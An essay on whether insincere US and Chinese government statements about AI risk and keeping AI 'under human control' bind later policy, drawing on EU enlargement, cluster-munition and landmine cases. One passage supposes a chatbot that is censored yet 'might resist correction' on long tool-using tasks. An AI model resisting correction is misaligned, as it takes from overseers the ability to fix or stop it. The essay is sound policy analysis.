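# Rhetorical entrapment: whether insincere government statements on AI risk constrain later policy

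## What Washington and Beijing have said about AI risk, and why their motives are doubted

Rhetorical entrapment happens when a government invokes an international norm for its own advantage and later has to act on it, because refusing would expose an inconsistency it cannot explain away. The term comes from research on these norms, the shared standards by which governments judge one another's conduct. The United States and China have both spoken publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2023, but observers doubt that either did so only out of worry.

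On 24 September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, told Donald Trump at a White House arrival ceremony that their countries have the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI development "always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). If a Chinese company later released a system that its own engineers could not reliably stop, and Chinese regulators let it run, a foreign minister could quote Xi's words to Beijing. Chinese diplomats could answer that he had spoken of a responsibility both countries share, that he had set no test or date, and that their regulators consider the system controlled. For rhetorical entrapment to occur, this exchange would have to harm Beijing in some way, or the prospect of it would have to change what Chinese officials decided beforehand.

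The two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), but the circumstances gave sceptics reasons to doubt their motives. Trump had written online that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quoted the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which Trump told Xi that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning, so the only official record of Trump's agreement at that point was Beijing's. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that one of Xi's main requests was for looser American controls on advanced chip exports. In her reading, the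 talk of human control allowed Beijing to "present itself as the responsible party".

A statement is tactical, or insincere, when a government makes it for some purpose other than the concern it expresses, even if the government also has that concern.

### The statements in date order

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out Beijing's position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry asked "R&D entities", the laboratories and companies that build AI, to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to make their systems open to review and tracing. It used softer language for governments, saying they should exchange information, agree norms by consensus and, in military matters, adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude". It presented the whole list as things China "would like to suggest". On 23 October, in the letter that opens the Chinese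 UN mission's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), ambassador Zhang Jun asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text to the General Assembly, and any member state can now quote it from a numbered UN document.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration. They wrote in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" so as to "identify, understand and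 as appropriate act". The phrase "as appropriate" leaves each government to decide for itself when to act. The only date they set was for a further meeting in 2024.

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that American diplomats had negotiated with more than 120 countries. The American representative told the Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution was weaker than her speech. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) excludes military AI and puts "promoting human oversight" deep in a long list of things to encourage, with human review of automated decisions as the example. Its firmest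 wording calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it contains nothing comparable about AI that people cannot stop.

The UN General Assembly then adopted a Chinese-led resolution on 1 July 2024, with American support and over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and again excludes military uses, but it is about helping developing countries build and use AI, and it does not mention loss of control. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session on the difficulties developing countries face. Such a report is an example of follow-up machinery, which means the meetings,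 monitoring bodies, reports and laws that bring a past statement back onto the agenda. The Assembly set up this follow-up for development but not for safety.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next notable statement came from Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, who answered a question on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate without a working brake. He said disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large danger in plain view that people neglect, and he wanted the UN at the centre of making "strong and effective rules". In the official English account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025),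 he also promised that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the adjective as "unrestrained". Ding did not define the term, but his promise concerned China's own conduct, which Chinese officials in these texts seldom discuss except to praise it.

Xi went further in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that "we must" keep improving "measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Elsewhere in the speech he offered 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for thirty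 countries, but he gave no figure, deadline or responsible agency for preventing loss of control.

Domestic documents can set much more concrete duties. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, described standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. Companies must test a chatbot against a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh the bank at least once a month. An inspector could quickly check whether a company had complied. But most of the test has little to do with losing control of an AI system.

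| Statement | Form | Who is to act | Duty that bears on human control | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese policy paper, circulated at the UN | AI developers | Ensure that AI stays under human control | Medium: an actor and an outcome, no test |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint statement | Signatory governments | Cooperate on frontier risks and act "as appropriate" | Low |
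| US-led resolution, March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Member states | Promote human oversight of automated decisions | Low on control, firmer on human rights |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Member states | None | None |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Spoken answer | China | Avoid "excessive" competition | Low |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Speech | "We", meaning all countries | Improve measures against loss of control | Low to medium: kinds of measure, no details |
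| Xi at the White House, September 2026 | Speech | China and the United States | Keep AI development under human control | Low |
| Chinese chatbot standards, March 2025 | Domestic document | Companies offering chatbots in China | Test against a fixed minimum of questions | High, mostly on content |

General Assembly resolutions of this sort are recommendations, and neither the Bletchley Declaration nor a leader's speech is legally binding. On loss of control in particular, neither government has promised in these texts to take or avoid any action that an outsider could identify, so a critic who wanted to hold either of them to its words could quote little more than a principle.

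### What "control" refers to

In the AI safety literature, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. It differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. The Bletchley signatories listed the two separately, as "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

Chinese usage is looser. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on Xi's Shanghai speech, noted that "controllability" (可控) has run through Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In July 2026 Xi instead used 失控, "loss of control". He had used it that January at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general, but Arcesati knew of no earlier case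 of him applying it to AI specifically. She thought it probably meant AI systems going wrong, but was less sure that China's leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' worry about alignment. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested to her a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power in an age of thinking machines.

A chatbot that reliably refuses to discuss democracy in Taiwan is under control in the censor's sense, but the same model might resist correction when given tools and a long task. If Beijing can choose which sense of "control" it meant, it can keep its word while doing very little, and anyone quoting Xi back to Chinese officials must first establish which sense he meant. His July wording makes that somewhat easier than the 2023 Initiative did, since a censor would hardly describe a forbidden answer as a failure to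 forestall loss of control.

### The evidence of tactical motive

The most persistent reason for doubting Beijing's motives is its opposition to American controls on chips and other technology, which Chinese officials have repeatedly criticized on the same occasions that they voiced concern about AI. In its 2023 Initiative, Beijing opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. At US-Chinese talks on AI risk in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to chip controls while the Americans complained of misuse, including by China, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, celebrated the July 2024 resolution, thanked the United States for its part in it, and then attacked a proposed Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, ABC News reported. In Shanghai, Xi called for human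 control and, almost immediately afterward, for opposition to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI".

Pairing safety language with complaints about export controls shows that Beijing has a use for that language whether or not it is afraid, because if AI risk is a shared problem, cooperation looks responsible and containment looks reckless. The pairing does not show that Beijing is insincere, since a government that truly feared an accident could resent export controls just as much.

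Prestige and markets are another motive. At the Shanghai conference, Xi celebrated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city and opened with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the same DigiChina collection, called it a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took Xi's presence at the conference as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk firm, wrote that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as distant and unimportant while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier and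 Chinese firms want customers abroad, leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns.

China's domestic chatbot standards of March 2025 list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville of the China Media Project examined sample questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, and found that they treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. He also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two returned a template about the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. The third recommended some programmes and also praised official initiatives. Colville argues that "AI safety" in Chinese usage puts the security of the regime first. He accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards, so his evidence is more about how Beijing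 ranks its priorities than about what it leaves out.

Washington's motives have been questioned too. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's representative warned governments not to let AI safety rules become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organization, which is a reason to discount its warning, but the charge can be judged on what the United States has done. In the March 2024 resolution, the United States endorsed "equitable access" to the benefits of safe AI and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. Its Treasury proposed the investment restrictions that June, ten days before the Assembly adopted China's resolution with American support.

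The other half of the charge is favouritism toward American companies. Roytburg pointed out that extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace of development are easiest for a few well-funded firms to manage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who urged such rules on the Security Council, run firms of that kind. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told the same meeting that the bigger danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. This is thin evidence about Washington's motives, because the proposals came from the companies and Trump was publicly refusing them. The suspicion fits better with the Biden administration's risk diplomacy, before the reversal of 2025, but even then it is inferred from who stood to benefit.

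China's critics suspect it of talking about AI safety to get chips, while critics of the United States suspect it of doing so to withhold the same chips from China.

### Those who read the statements as real concern

Some of the people who follow Chinese AI policy most closely think Beijing's worry about AI risk is real. Colville, who disagrees, named three. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that Chinese policy documents have begun to include international concerns, some of them existential, under the vague heading of "AI safety". Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, found "a surprising consensus" with developers abroad on guarding against catastrophic risk in a pledge that leading Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

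Colville answered that ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had also contributed to the chatbot standards, so they probably shared the party's idea of safety. This is a fair warning that people can use the same words and mean different things. But it does not show that the companies or their regulators are indifferent to catastrophe, since a state can censor its chatbots and also be afraid of them.

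The Shanghai speech slightly strengthened the case that Beijing's concern is sincere. Lu observed in the DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to mention safety last in their remarks on AI, or only as a formality, whereas Xi gave prominence to "inherent and secondary" risks and asked for early warning. Arcesati took the word "inherent" as a hint that Xi might be thinking of flaws in the models themselves. Schaefer expected stricter testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Lu's point about timing can also support either side, because a country whose models approach the frontier has more to gain from sounding responsible and more to fear from its own models. She would not say whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic".

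The best evidence of American concern in 2026 comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was out of step with President Trump. Two days after Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, it was reported that Bessent had proposed to China a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's diplomacy did not match its public posture. If so, a government's public statements may also be insincere in playing down a danger that it takes seriously in negotiations.

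### Why the question of constraint can stand apart

Outsiders can't easily tell what either government believes. A government that feared AI and one that was acting strategically would have made much the same statements, since both benefit from sounding responsible. Officials within a government may also have different motives. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from five Chinese ministries and agencies, and from the party's foreign affairs office, at the May 2024 meeting. According to Geopolitechs, diplomats from the Foreign Ministry's North American department mainly led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical negotiations on AI. An official at the science ministry may have worried about losing control of AI systems while a diplomat in the same delegation saw a chance to negotiate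 over chips, so no single "Chinese" motive would describe them both.

A government's actions don't always reveal its motives either, because different motives can lead to the same policy. Media reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. Arcesati could not tell whether that would reflect fear of misaligned AI or a wish to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

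Whether a government was sincere is a separate question from whether its statement constrained it, meaning that later policy differed from what it would have been had the government said nothing. A leader who means every word may still drop the matter once acting on it requires sacrifices. When a leader speaks only to win approval, ministries, allies or rivals may take the words seriously and expect action.

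Motive still complicates the evidence. If China passed a law in 2027 requiring a working shutdown mechanism in every advanced model, its leaders might well have done so without Xi's speech because they already feared loss of control. In that case, the law would not show whether the speech had any effect. Better evidence would come from cases in which a government wanted to do something else, someone confronted it with its earlier statement, and it gave way. To recognise such a case, observers have to know what the government wanted when it made the decision, which they can often learn from draft rules, budgets and the complaints of ministries that lost the argument. They do not need to know what Xi privately thought in the White House in September 2026.

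## The case that insincere words bind

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which he meant that people who only pretend to care about the common good may still have to behave somewhat better because of the pretence. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the assembly that drafted the American constitution in 1787 with the one that drafted a French constitution between 1789 and 1791. In both, delegates with obvious interests to protect tended to argue from principle. Suppose a landowner wants only landowners to vote. He can hardly give his own advantage as the reason, so he says that voters need a stake in the country. If a merchant then shows that he has a stake too, the landowner must either let him vote or reveal that the principle was a pretext.

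On Elster's account, a principle that fits the speaker's interest too neatly looks suspicious, so a careful hypocrite asks for a little less than he wants. He also looks like an opportunist if he drops the principle when it stops suiting him. Both pressures depend on an audience. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret, which made bargaining easier. The French delegates spoke before crowded galleries, which pushed them toward principle but also made it harder to back out of a bad position.

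### From pretext to pressure

Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) applied this reasoning to governments. He calls the strategic use of norm-based arguments "rhetorical action". In his theory, governments belong to a community and accept its values in general, but pursue their own material interests in particular decisions. A government that cites a norm to support what it wants gains what Schimmelfennig calls "cheap legitimacy". If the norm later conflicts with its interests, other members can shame the government by pointing to its earlier statements.

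Schimmelfennig allows that a government that meant its original statement may be ashamed of breaking its word, while one that made it for calculated reasons may still worry about its standing with other governments. Either can try to escape by downplaying the norm, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies, or citing a competing one. He thinks this is harder when the norm is clear, and that a government caught twisting norms loses credibility in later arguments. Governments that give in usually keep their original preferences and only stop defending them in public and obstructing the others.

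Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, argued that scholars should stop trying to work out what speakers believe. In their model of "rhetorical coercion", a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public. The claimant describes the issue and proposes a policy that supposedly follows from that description. The opponent can dispute either. The claimant wins when the opponent runs out of replies the public would accept, even though nobody has changed the opponent's mind.

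Their main case is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Israeli politicians had long tied full citizenship to military service, and Druze leaders asked why men who served did not receive equal treatment. Officials could not easily reject this link because they used it themselves to resist similar demands from other Arab citizens, most of whom did not serve.

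In Krebs and Jackson's model, a widely held belief can corner an opponent just as well as the opponent's own earlier promise can. But an earlier statement rules out some replies. Chinese diplomats, for example, can't comfortably tell the UN that human control of AI is a foreign preoccupation after their president has called for it in Shanghai and at the White House.

### Five premises and a condition

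These accounts differ over psychology, but one argument can be built from them. It has five premises:

1. A government publicly justifies itself by appealing to a norm.
2. When the government departs from the norm, someone with standing quotes the statement back to it. Having standing means that the audience will take the complaint seriously from this person or government.
3. The audience shares the norm, and the government wants that audience's approval or cooperation.
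4. The government has no excuse that the audience would accept.
5. The inconsistency would cost the government more than keeping its word.

If all five hold, a self-interested government keeps its word. None of them depends on what the speaker believed. Critics can quote a president's statement about AI risk against the president, whether the president believed it or only read it out to please foreign guests. The audience may well suspect insincerity, but that helps the speaker only if "we never meant it" would count as an excuse, and governments rarely want to say that aloud.

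The last four premises can be turned into a rough condition. A government keeps its word when

**k < p(1 − r)h**

where k is the cost of compliance, p is the chance that someone calls the government out, r is the share of blame that an excuse removes, and h is the hypocrisy cost, meaning what the government loses in support, reputation or bargaining position if its conduct visibly contradicts its words and it has no excuse at all. The right-hand side is the loss that a government should expect, on average, from breaking its word.

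In an example with invented numbers, a government has promised to keep AI under human control, and its largest AI company wants to skip an expensive shutdown test. Requiring the test would lose the government 10 units of whatever it values. If it waives the test, it sees an even chance that someone will confront it (p = 0.5). It has an excuse that would remove 40 percent of the blame (r = 0.4), and it would lose 60 units if exposed without an excuse (h = 60). The expected loss from breaking its word is 0.5 × 0.6 × 60 = 18, so it requires the test. If its lawyers then find an excuse that removes 80 percent of the blame, the expected loss falls to 6, and the government lets the company skip the test. The decision changes once the excuse removes more than two-thirds of the blame.

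Belief can reduce k, the burden of complying, because a government that really fears losing control of AI gets something it wants from the test. A sincere government is therefore more likely to comply, but a cynical one also complies if the right-hand side is large enough. Critics might object to skipping the test even if the government had never mentioned human control, so only the additional blame caused by the earlier statement counts as that statement's effect.

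The formula leaves out half-measures. A government can often incur only part of k, announce that it has acted, and use this as a new excuse. The formula also treats r as fixed, although a government can keep r high by choosing vague words, such as "as appropriate" in the Bletchley Declaration.

### The eastern enlargement of the European Union

The founding case for rhetorical entrapment is the European Community's debate over eastern enlargement. In the early 1990s, its twelve members had to decide what to offer the countries that were leaving communism. Only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to let them join.

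Schimmelfennig traces most of these preferences to self-interest. Germany stood to gain from trade with its eastern neighbours and from their stability. Britain's Conservative government seems to have hoped that a wider Community would integrate less deeply. Farm and regional spending made up about 80 percent of the Community's budget. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland received much of this money, and the applicants were poor and agricultural. One estimate he cites put the applicants' output at 3 percent of the Union's, but their productive land at 44 percent. French leaders were reluctant too, and observers usually attributed this to fear that the new members would side with Germany.

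The applicants could not force the Union to admit them. Most did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the Union, while they accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the average member's external trade, so they could not credibly threaten to close their markets. Britain and Germany had no good threat either, since both had far more at stake in the existing Community than in the east.

At first, the outcome matched the distribution of power. In 1990 the Community offered association, which meant trade and cooperation without a promise of membership. Portugal blocked further concessions on textiles, France on beef and Spain on steel. In the first agreements, signed in December 1991, the Community recognised that membership was the associated countries' final objective but did not adopt it as its own.

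But Western European leaders had long talked in grander terms. In their founding treaty, the six original members had called on other European peoples who shared their ideal to join them, and had given any European state the right to apply. Leaders repeated the theme through the Cold War, when they had little prospect of having to act on it because the Soviet Union would not have let Poland or Hungary join. As late as December 1989, with communist governments falling, they declared at Strasbourg that their objective was "overcoming the divisions of Europe". None of this promised membership, but the new governments in Warsaw, Prague and Budapest chose to treat it as a promise.

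They pressed the point for years. Poland's chief negotiator said the historic goal of the talks was to "give Europe back to Poland, and Poland back to Europe". Critics of the trade terms called them an "economic Yalta", after the 1945 conference that many Poles associate with the West's abandonment of their country. In 1994 the Czech president, Václav Havel, warned the European Parliament that if the Union did not broaden, Europe's future could fall to "fanatics, populists, and demagogues".

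The Community moved in small steps. At Lisbon in June 1992, its leaders accepted that the Union should be open to European states that met its conditions. At Copenhagen in June 1993, they agreed that the associated countries "shall become members" and listed criteria, including stable democracy, respect for minorities and a working market economy. They adopted a preparation strategy in 1994, and at Madrid in December 1995 they asked the Commission, the Union's executive, to speed up its assessment of each applicant. Negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia began in March 1998. These five and three other formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

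The Copenhagen criteria let reluctant governments delay by telling applicants they were not ready, but that excuse became less convincing once a country had met the criteria. By 1996–97, Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on liberty, was giving all five countries invited to negotiate its best rating for political rights and its second-best for civil liberties. Lithuania had the same ratings but was left waiting, which the Commission justified by citing the country's weaker economy.

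Schimmelfennig finds no sign that voters punished governments for opposing enlargement. Public support for enlargement was low and fell over time, and no government had to fear losing an election over the issue. The pressure came from other governments and from the Commission, so the case offers little evidence about the domestic penalties that survey experiments on audience costs are designed to measure.

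### Rival explanations

Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence of what the reluctant leaders were thinking. His theory predicts that opponents will fall silent, but silence is hard to interpret. A government may say nothing because it has no respectable argument left, because another government has bought it off, or because it expects to prevail later in private.

He rejects the second possibility. The members opened negotiations before they had settled the necessary reforms of farm and regional spending, and the countries that paid most into the budget fiercely opposed raising its ceiling. Nobody had offered Spain or Portugal enough money to leave them better off.

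The last possibility is harder to dismiss. Every member kept its veto over the final accession treaties, so a leader who agreed to the principle in 1993 accepted a burden that would fall years later, if at all, and perhaps on a successor. In terms of the condition above, k was small at each step. Ulrich Sedelmeier, in his contribution to *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), observes that accession treaties typically favour existing members heavily because new members have so much to lose if talks fail. Reluctant governments could therefore shift much of the burden onto the applicants. In his own contribution to this debate, Schimmelfennig argues that rhetorical action produced the general decision to enlarge, while ordinary bargaining shaped the terms.

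Other scholars, including Christina Schneider and Milada Vachudova, doubt that enlargement was as puzzling as he claimed, since members' interests might have led to it anyway. Vachudova and Andrew Moravcsik argued in 2003 that enlargement promised long-run economic and political gains at a modest cost. If they are right, k was close to zero or even negative for the Union as a whole, and the speeches did not drive the decision, which governments already had good reasons to make. But this argument explains Germany's behaviour much better than Spain's.

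Sedelmeier disagrees with Schimmelfennig for a different reason. He thinks European leaders meant much of what they said and held themselves to it because they had absorbed the Community's norms. If he is right, the case shows that sincere words bind, which is less surprising. This is hard to settle from the record, since we would expect the same speeches and votes on either account. The treatment of the applicants before 1992 favours Schimmelfennig, because governments that sincerely believed in the pan-European promise would probably not have begun by protecting their own producers from Polish steel and Hungarian beef.

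### Ukraine's candidacy

Ukraine's application for membership in February 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, unexpectedly tested the theory again. The Union had avoided offering Ukraine any prospect of joining. After Dutch voters rejected Ukraine's association agreement in a 2016 referendum, the Dutch government ratified it only once all members had stated that the agreement did not put Ukraine on a path to membership.

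The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, was still non-committal about Ukraine joining the EU when he addressed Ukraine's parliament in the spring of 2022. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then said he had asked Rutte to state publicly whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the Union, according to *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog. This is an almost pure case of rhetorical coercion, because Zelenskyy did not need Rutte to agree with him as long as any refusal would have to be made publicly to people under bombardment. In June 2022 the EU's leaders made Ukraine a candidate, and in December 2023 they agreed to open negotiations.

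Antoaneta Dimitrova, writing in the collection by Leuffen and colleagues, thinks much of the effect came from Zelenskyy's argument to European audiences that Ukrainians were fighting for Europe's own values. European leaders began to repeat it. Charles Michel, who chaired the leaders' meetings, told Zelenskyy in May 2022 that Ukrainians were "fighting for our common European principles". A year later he urged the Union to be ready for new members by 2030 and to keep its promises.

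Fear of Russia is the obvious rival explanation for the Union's offer of membership to Ukraine. Dimitrova answers that the threat alone did not require such an offer, since the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without one. She adds that growing Russian and Chinese influence in the western Balkans had not sped up enlargement there, and that the Union responded much less decisively when Russia attacked Georgia in 2008. These comparisons help her case only a little, because the invasion of 2022 was a far larger shock than the earlier events. It could have changed the Union's policy and its leaders' language at the same time.

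Schimmelfennig agrees with much of her analysis but thinks the norm itself had shifted. In the 1990s, applicants had to show they were liberal democracies. In 2022, European leaders justified their decision by citing Ukraine's resistance to Russia and said little about whether it had made progress against corruption. He expects attention to return to Ukraine's shortcomings if the military threat recedes, which would give reluctant members their excuse back.

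Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was unmoved by appeals to democratic values. He threatened for weeks to block the opening of negotiations, then left the room while the other leaders made the decision. Around the same time, the Commission released €10.2 billion for Hungary that it had frozen over rule-of-law violations. Dimitrova treats this as a deal, which seems the only plausible reading.

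Poland is the more interesting exception, because its leaders had been among Ukraine's loudest supporters. In September 2023, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia banned imports of Ukrainian grain after protests by farmers. Kyiv could quote many public statements by Polish politicians, but acting on those statements now carried a much greater risk of losing farmers' votes.

Sedelmeier tested the theory more widely on eleven episodes in which members vetoed steps toward enlarging the Union or NATO. The theory predicts that a government will veto only if it can justify the veto by the community's norms or has drifted from those norms itself. By his coding, three episodes clearly fit, four clearly don't, and four are ambiguous. Those that don't fit include the case of Greece, a democracy that blocked North Macedonia from both organizations for about a decade because of a dispute over its name.

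Two of the three successes are the vetoes by Turkey and Hungary against Sweden's entry to NATO. They fit because the theory predicts that shame won't work on governments that have moved away from the community's democratic identity. This is reasonable, but it means that a failure of rhetorical pressure can count as a success for the theory. Schimmelfennig objected that formal vetoes are rare and that a fair test would include the many decisions in which nobody cast one. He also accepted that entrapment no longer works on leaders such as Orbán once they stop caring about the West's approval.

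Politicians can also avoid rhetorical entrapment by saying nothing. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* reports that as public support for Ukraine consolidated, radical parties of the left and right largely stopped discussing its candidacy. They stayed consistent and became increasingly marginal in the debate. The war strengthened the support of those who already favoured enlargement, but it did not convert the opponents. Schimmelfennig never claimed that opponents would be converted, only that they would give way. But a party that has gone quiet can speak up again later without having to explain an earlier statement.

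### Britain and cluster munitions

Enlargement was a decision about admitting states to a group whose members had much in common. The weapons cases are closer to AI risk because they involve powerful governments giving up something their armed forces wanted.

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Britain used them in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, and initially resisted a ban, but accepted one in May 2008. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, Margarita Petrova (2016) attributes the change partly to campaigners who used the government's own humanitarian claims against it.

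British officials had defended their cluster munitions by distinguishing "dumb" ones from "smart" ones. In March 2007 they withdrew the dumb ones and kept others, including a shell whose bomblets were designed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact. Officials justified keeping these by citing a low failure rate. Researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that clears mines, then studied sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had used the same type of bomblet in 2006. They estimated that around a tenth had failed to explode, many times the rate that manufacturers and governments had quoted from tests.

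The British excuse was specific, so critics could check it, and r fell once they had. A vaguer defence, such as an assurance that the armed forces take every care, would have been less persuasive at first but much harder to refute. On 28 May 2008, while diplomats were finishing the treaty in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up its remaining cluster munitions.

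Besides embarrassment, Petrova identifies a second mechanism, "normative enticement", which is the prospect of praise. By changing sides, Britain could present itself as a leader of the ban instead of one of its last opponents. Praise offsets some of the burden of compliance, so it lowers k, while shaming raises the right-hand side. Military conditions lowered k too. Several retired British commanders publicly supported a ban, and the negotiators allowed treaty members to keep fighting alongside allies outside it, above all the United States. Britain gave up a weapon it could do without, so the episode doesn't show that the same pressure would have worked on one its generals considered essential.

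### The United States and landmines

In September 1994, Bill Clinton told the UN General Assembly that the world should work toward the eventual elimination of antipersonnel landmines. For the next twenty years, campaigners and sympathetic members of Congress pressed the United States to act on that statement.

*Influence and Outcome*, a thesis on how the policy took shape, describes a "very public and rancorous debate" in spring 1996 over whether the United States would lead a landmine ban or even join one. American troops had just gone to Bosnia, where mines lay under the frozen ground, and their commanders worried openly about the thaw. But when other governments agreed on a complete ban at Oslo in 1997 and signed it in Ottawa that December, the United States stayed out. It had wanted an exception for South Korea, where mines help defend against an invasion from the North.

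Adam Bower continues the story in *Entrapping Gulliver*. Successive administrations tried to soften the criticism by accepting more and more of the campaigners' view that mines do unacceptable harm to civilians, while still refusing to sign the treaty. This forced officials to look for alternatives to mines, and the armed forces gradually changed their doctrine, tactics and purchasing. Each change made the next concession easier. In 2014, Barack Obama's administration announced that it would follow almost all of the treaty's terms, despite long-standing military opposition and with American forces still fighting abroad.

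The simple condition treats k as fixed, but in Bower's account the concessions themselves reduced it, because an army that has spent years developing substitutes for a weapon loses less when it gives the weapon up. Bower had argued in *Norms without the great powers* (2015) that the landmine treaty changed the behaviour even of governments that never joined, including the United States. If so, part of the pressure came from a widely accepted legal standard, and Clinton's speech alone might have achieved much less.

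The United States kept its exception for Korea despite all of this. Groves and Bromund (2010), in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that joining would seriously weaken the defence of the United States and its allies, "particularly in Korea". Obama did not join the treaty, and he exempted the Korean peninsula from his policy. Campaigners never found an answer to the argument about Korea that enough of the American audience accepted, so r stayed high for Korea while it fell almost everywhere else.

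In January 2020, Donald Trump's administration cancelled Obama's limits and let commanders plan to use mines outside Korea, provided the mines could destroy or deactivate themselves. Joe Biden restored the limits in June 2022. In November 2024, with Russian troops advancing in eastern Ukraine, he approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which was itself a party to the Ottawa treaty. In December 2025, The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the military to drop Biden's restrictions.

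These reversals count against any strong claim that a government stays bound by its words. Trump's officials faced the same quotations as Obama's, but they did not depend on the approval of the people quoting them. On this evidence, h depends more on the administration and its supporters than on the country, and an election can remove much of it in a day. Biden's decision is more damaging to the theory in one respect, because he did care about that audience and had restored the policy himself. The prospect of Ukrainian defeats raised k, and American officials could offer the excuse that the mines ran on batteries and would become inert within weeks, and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas.

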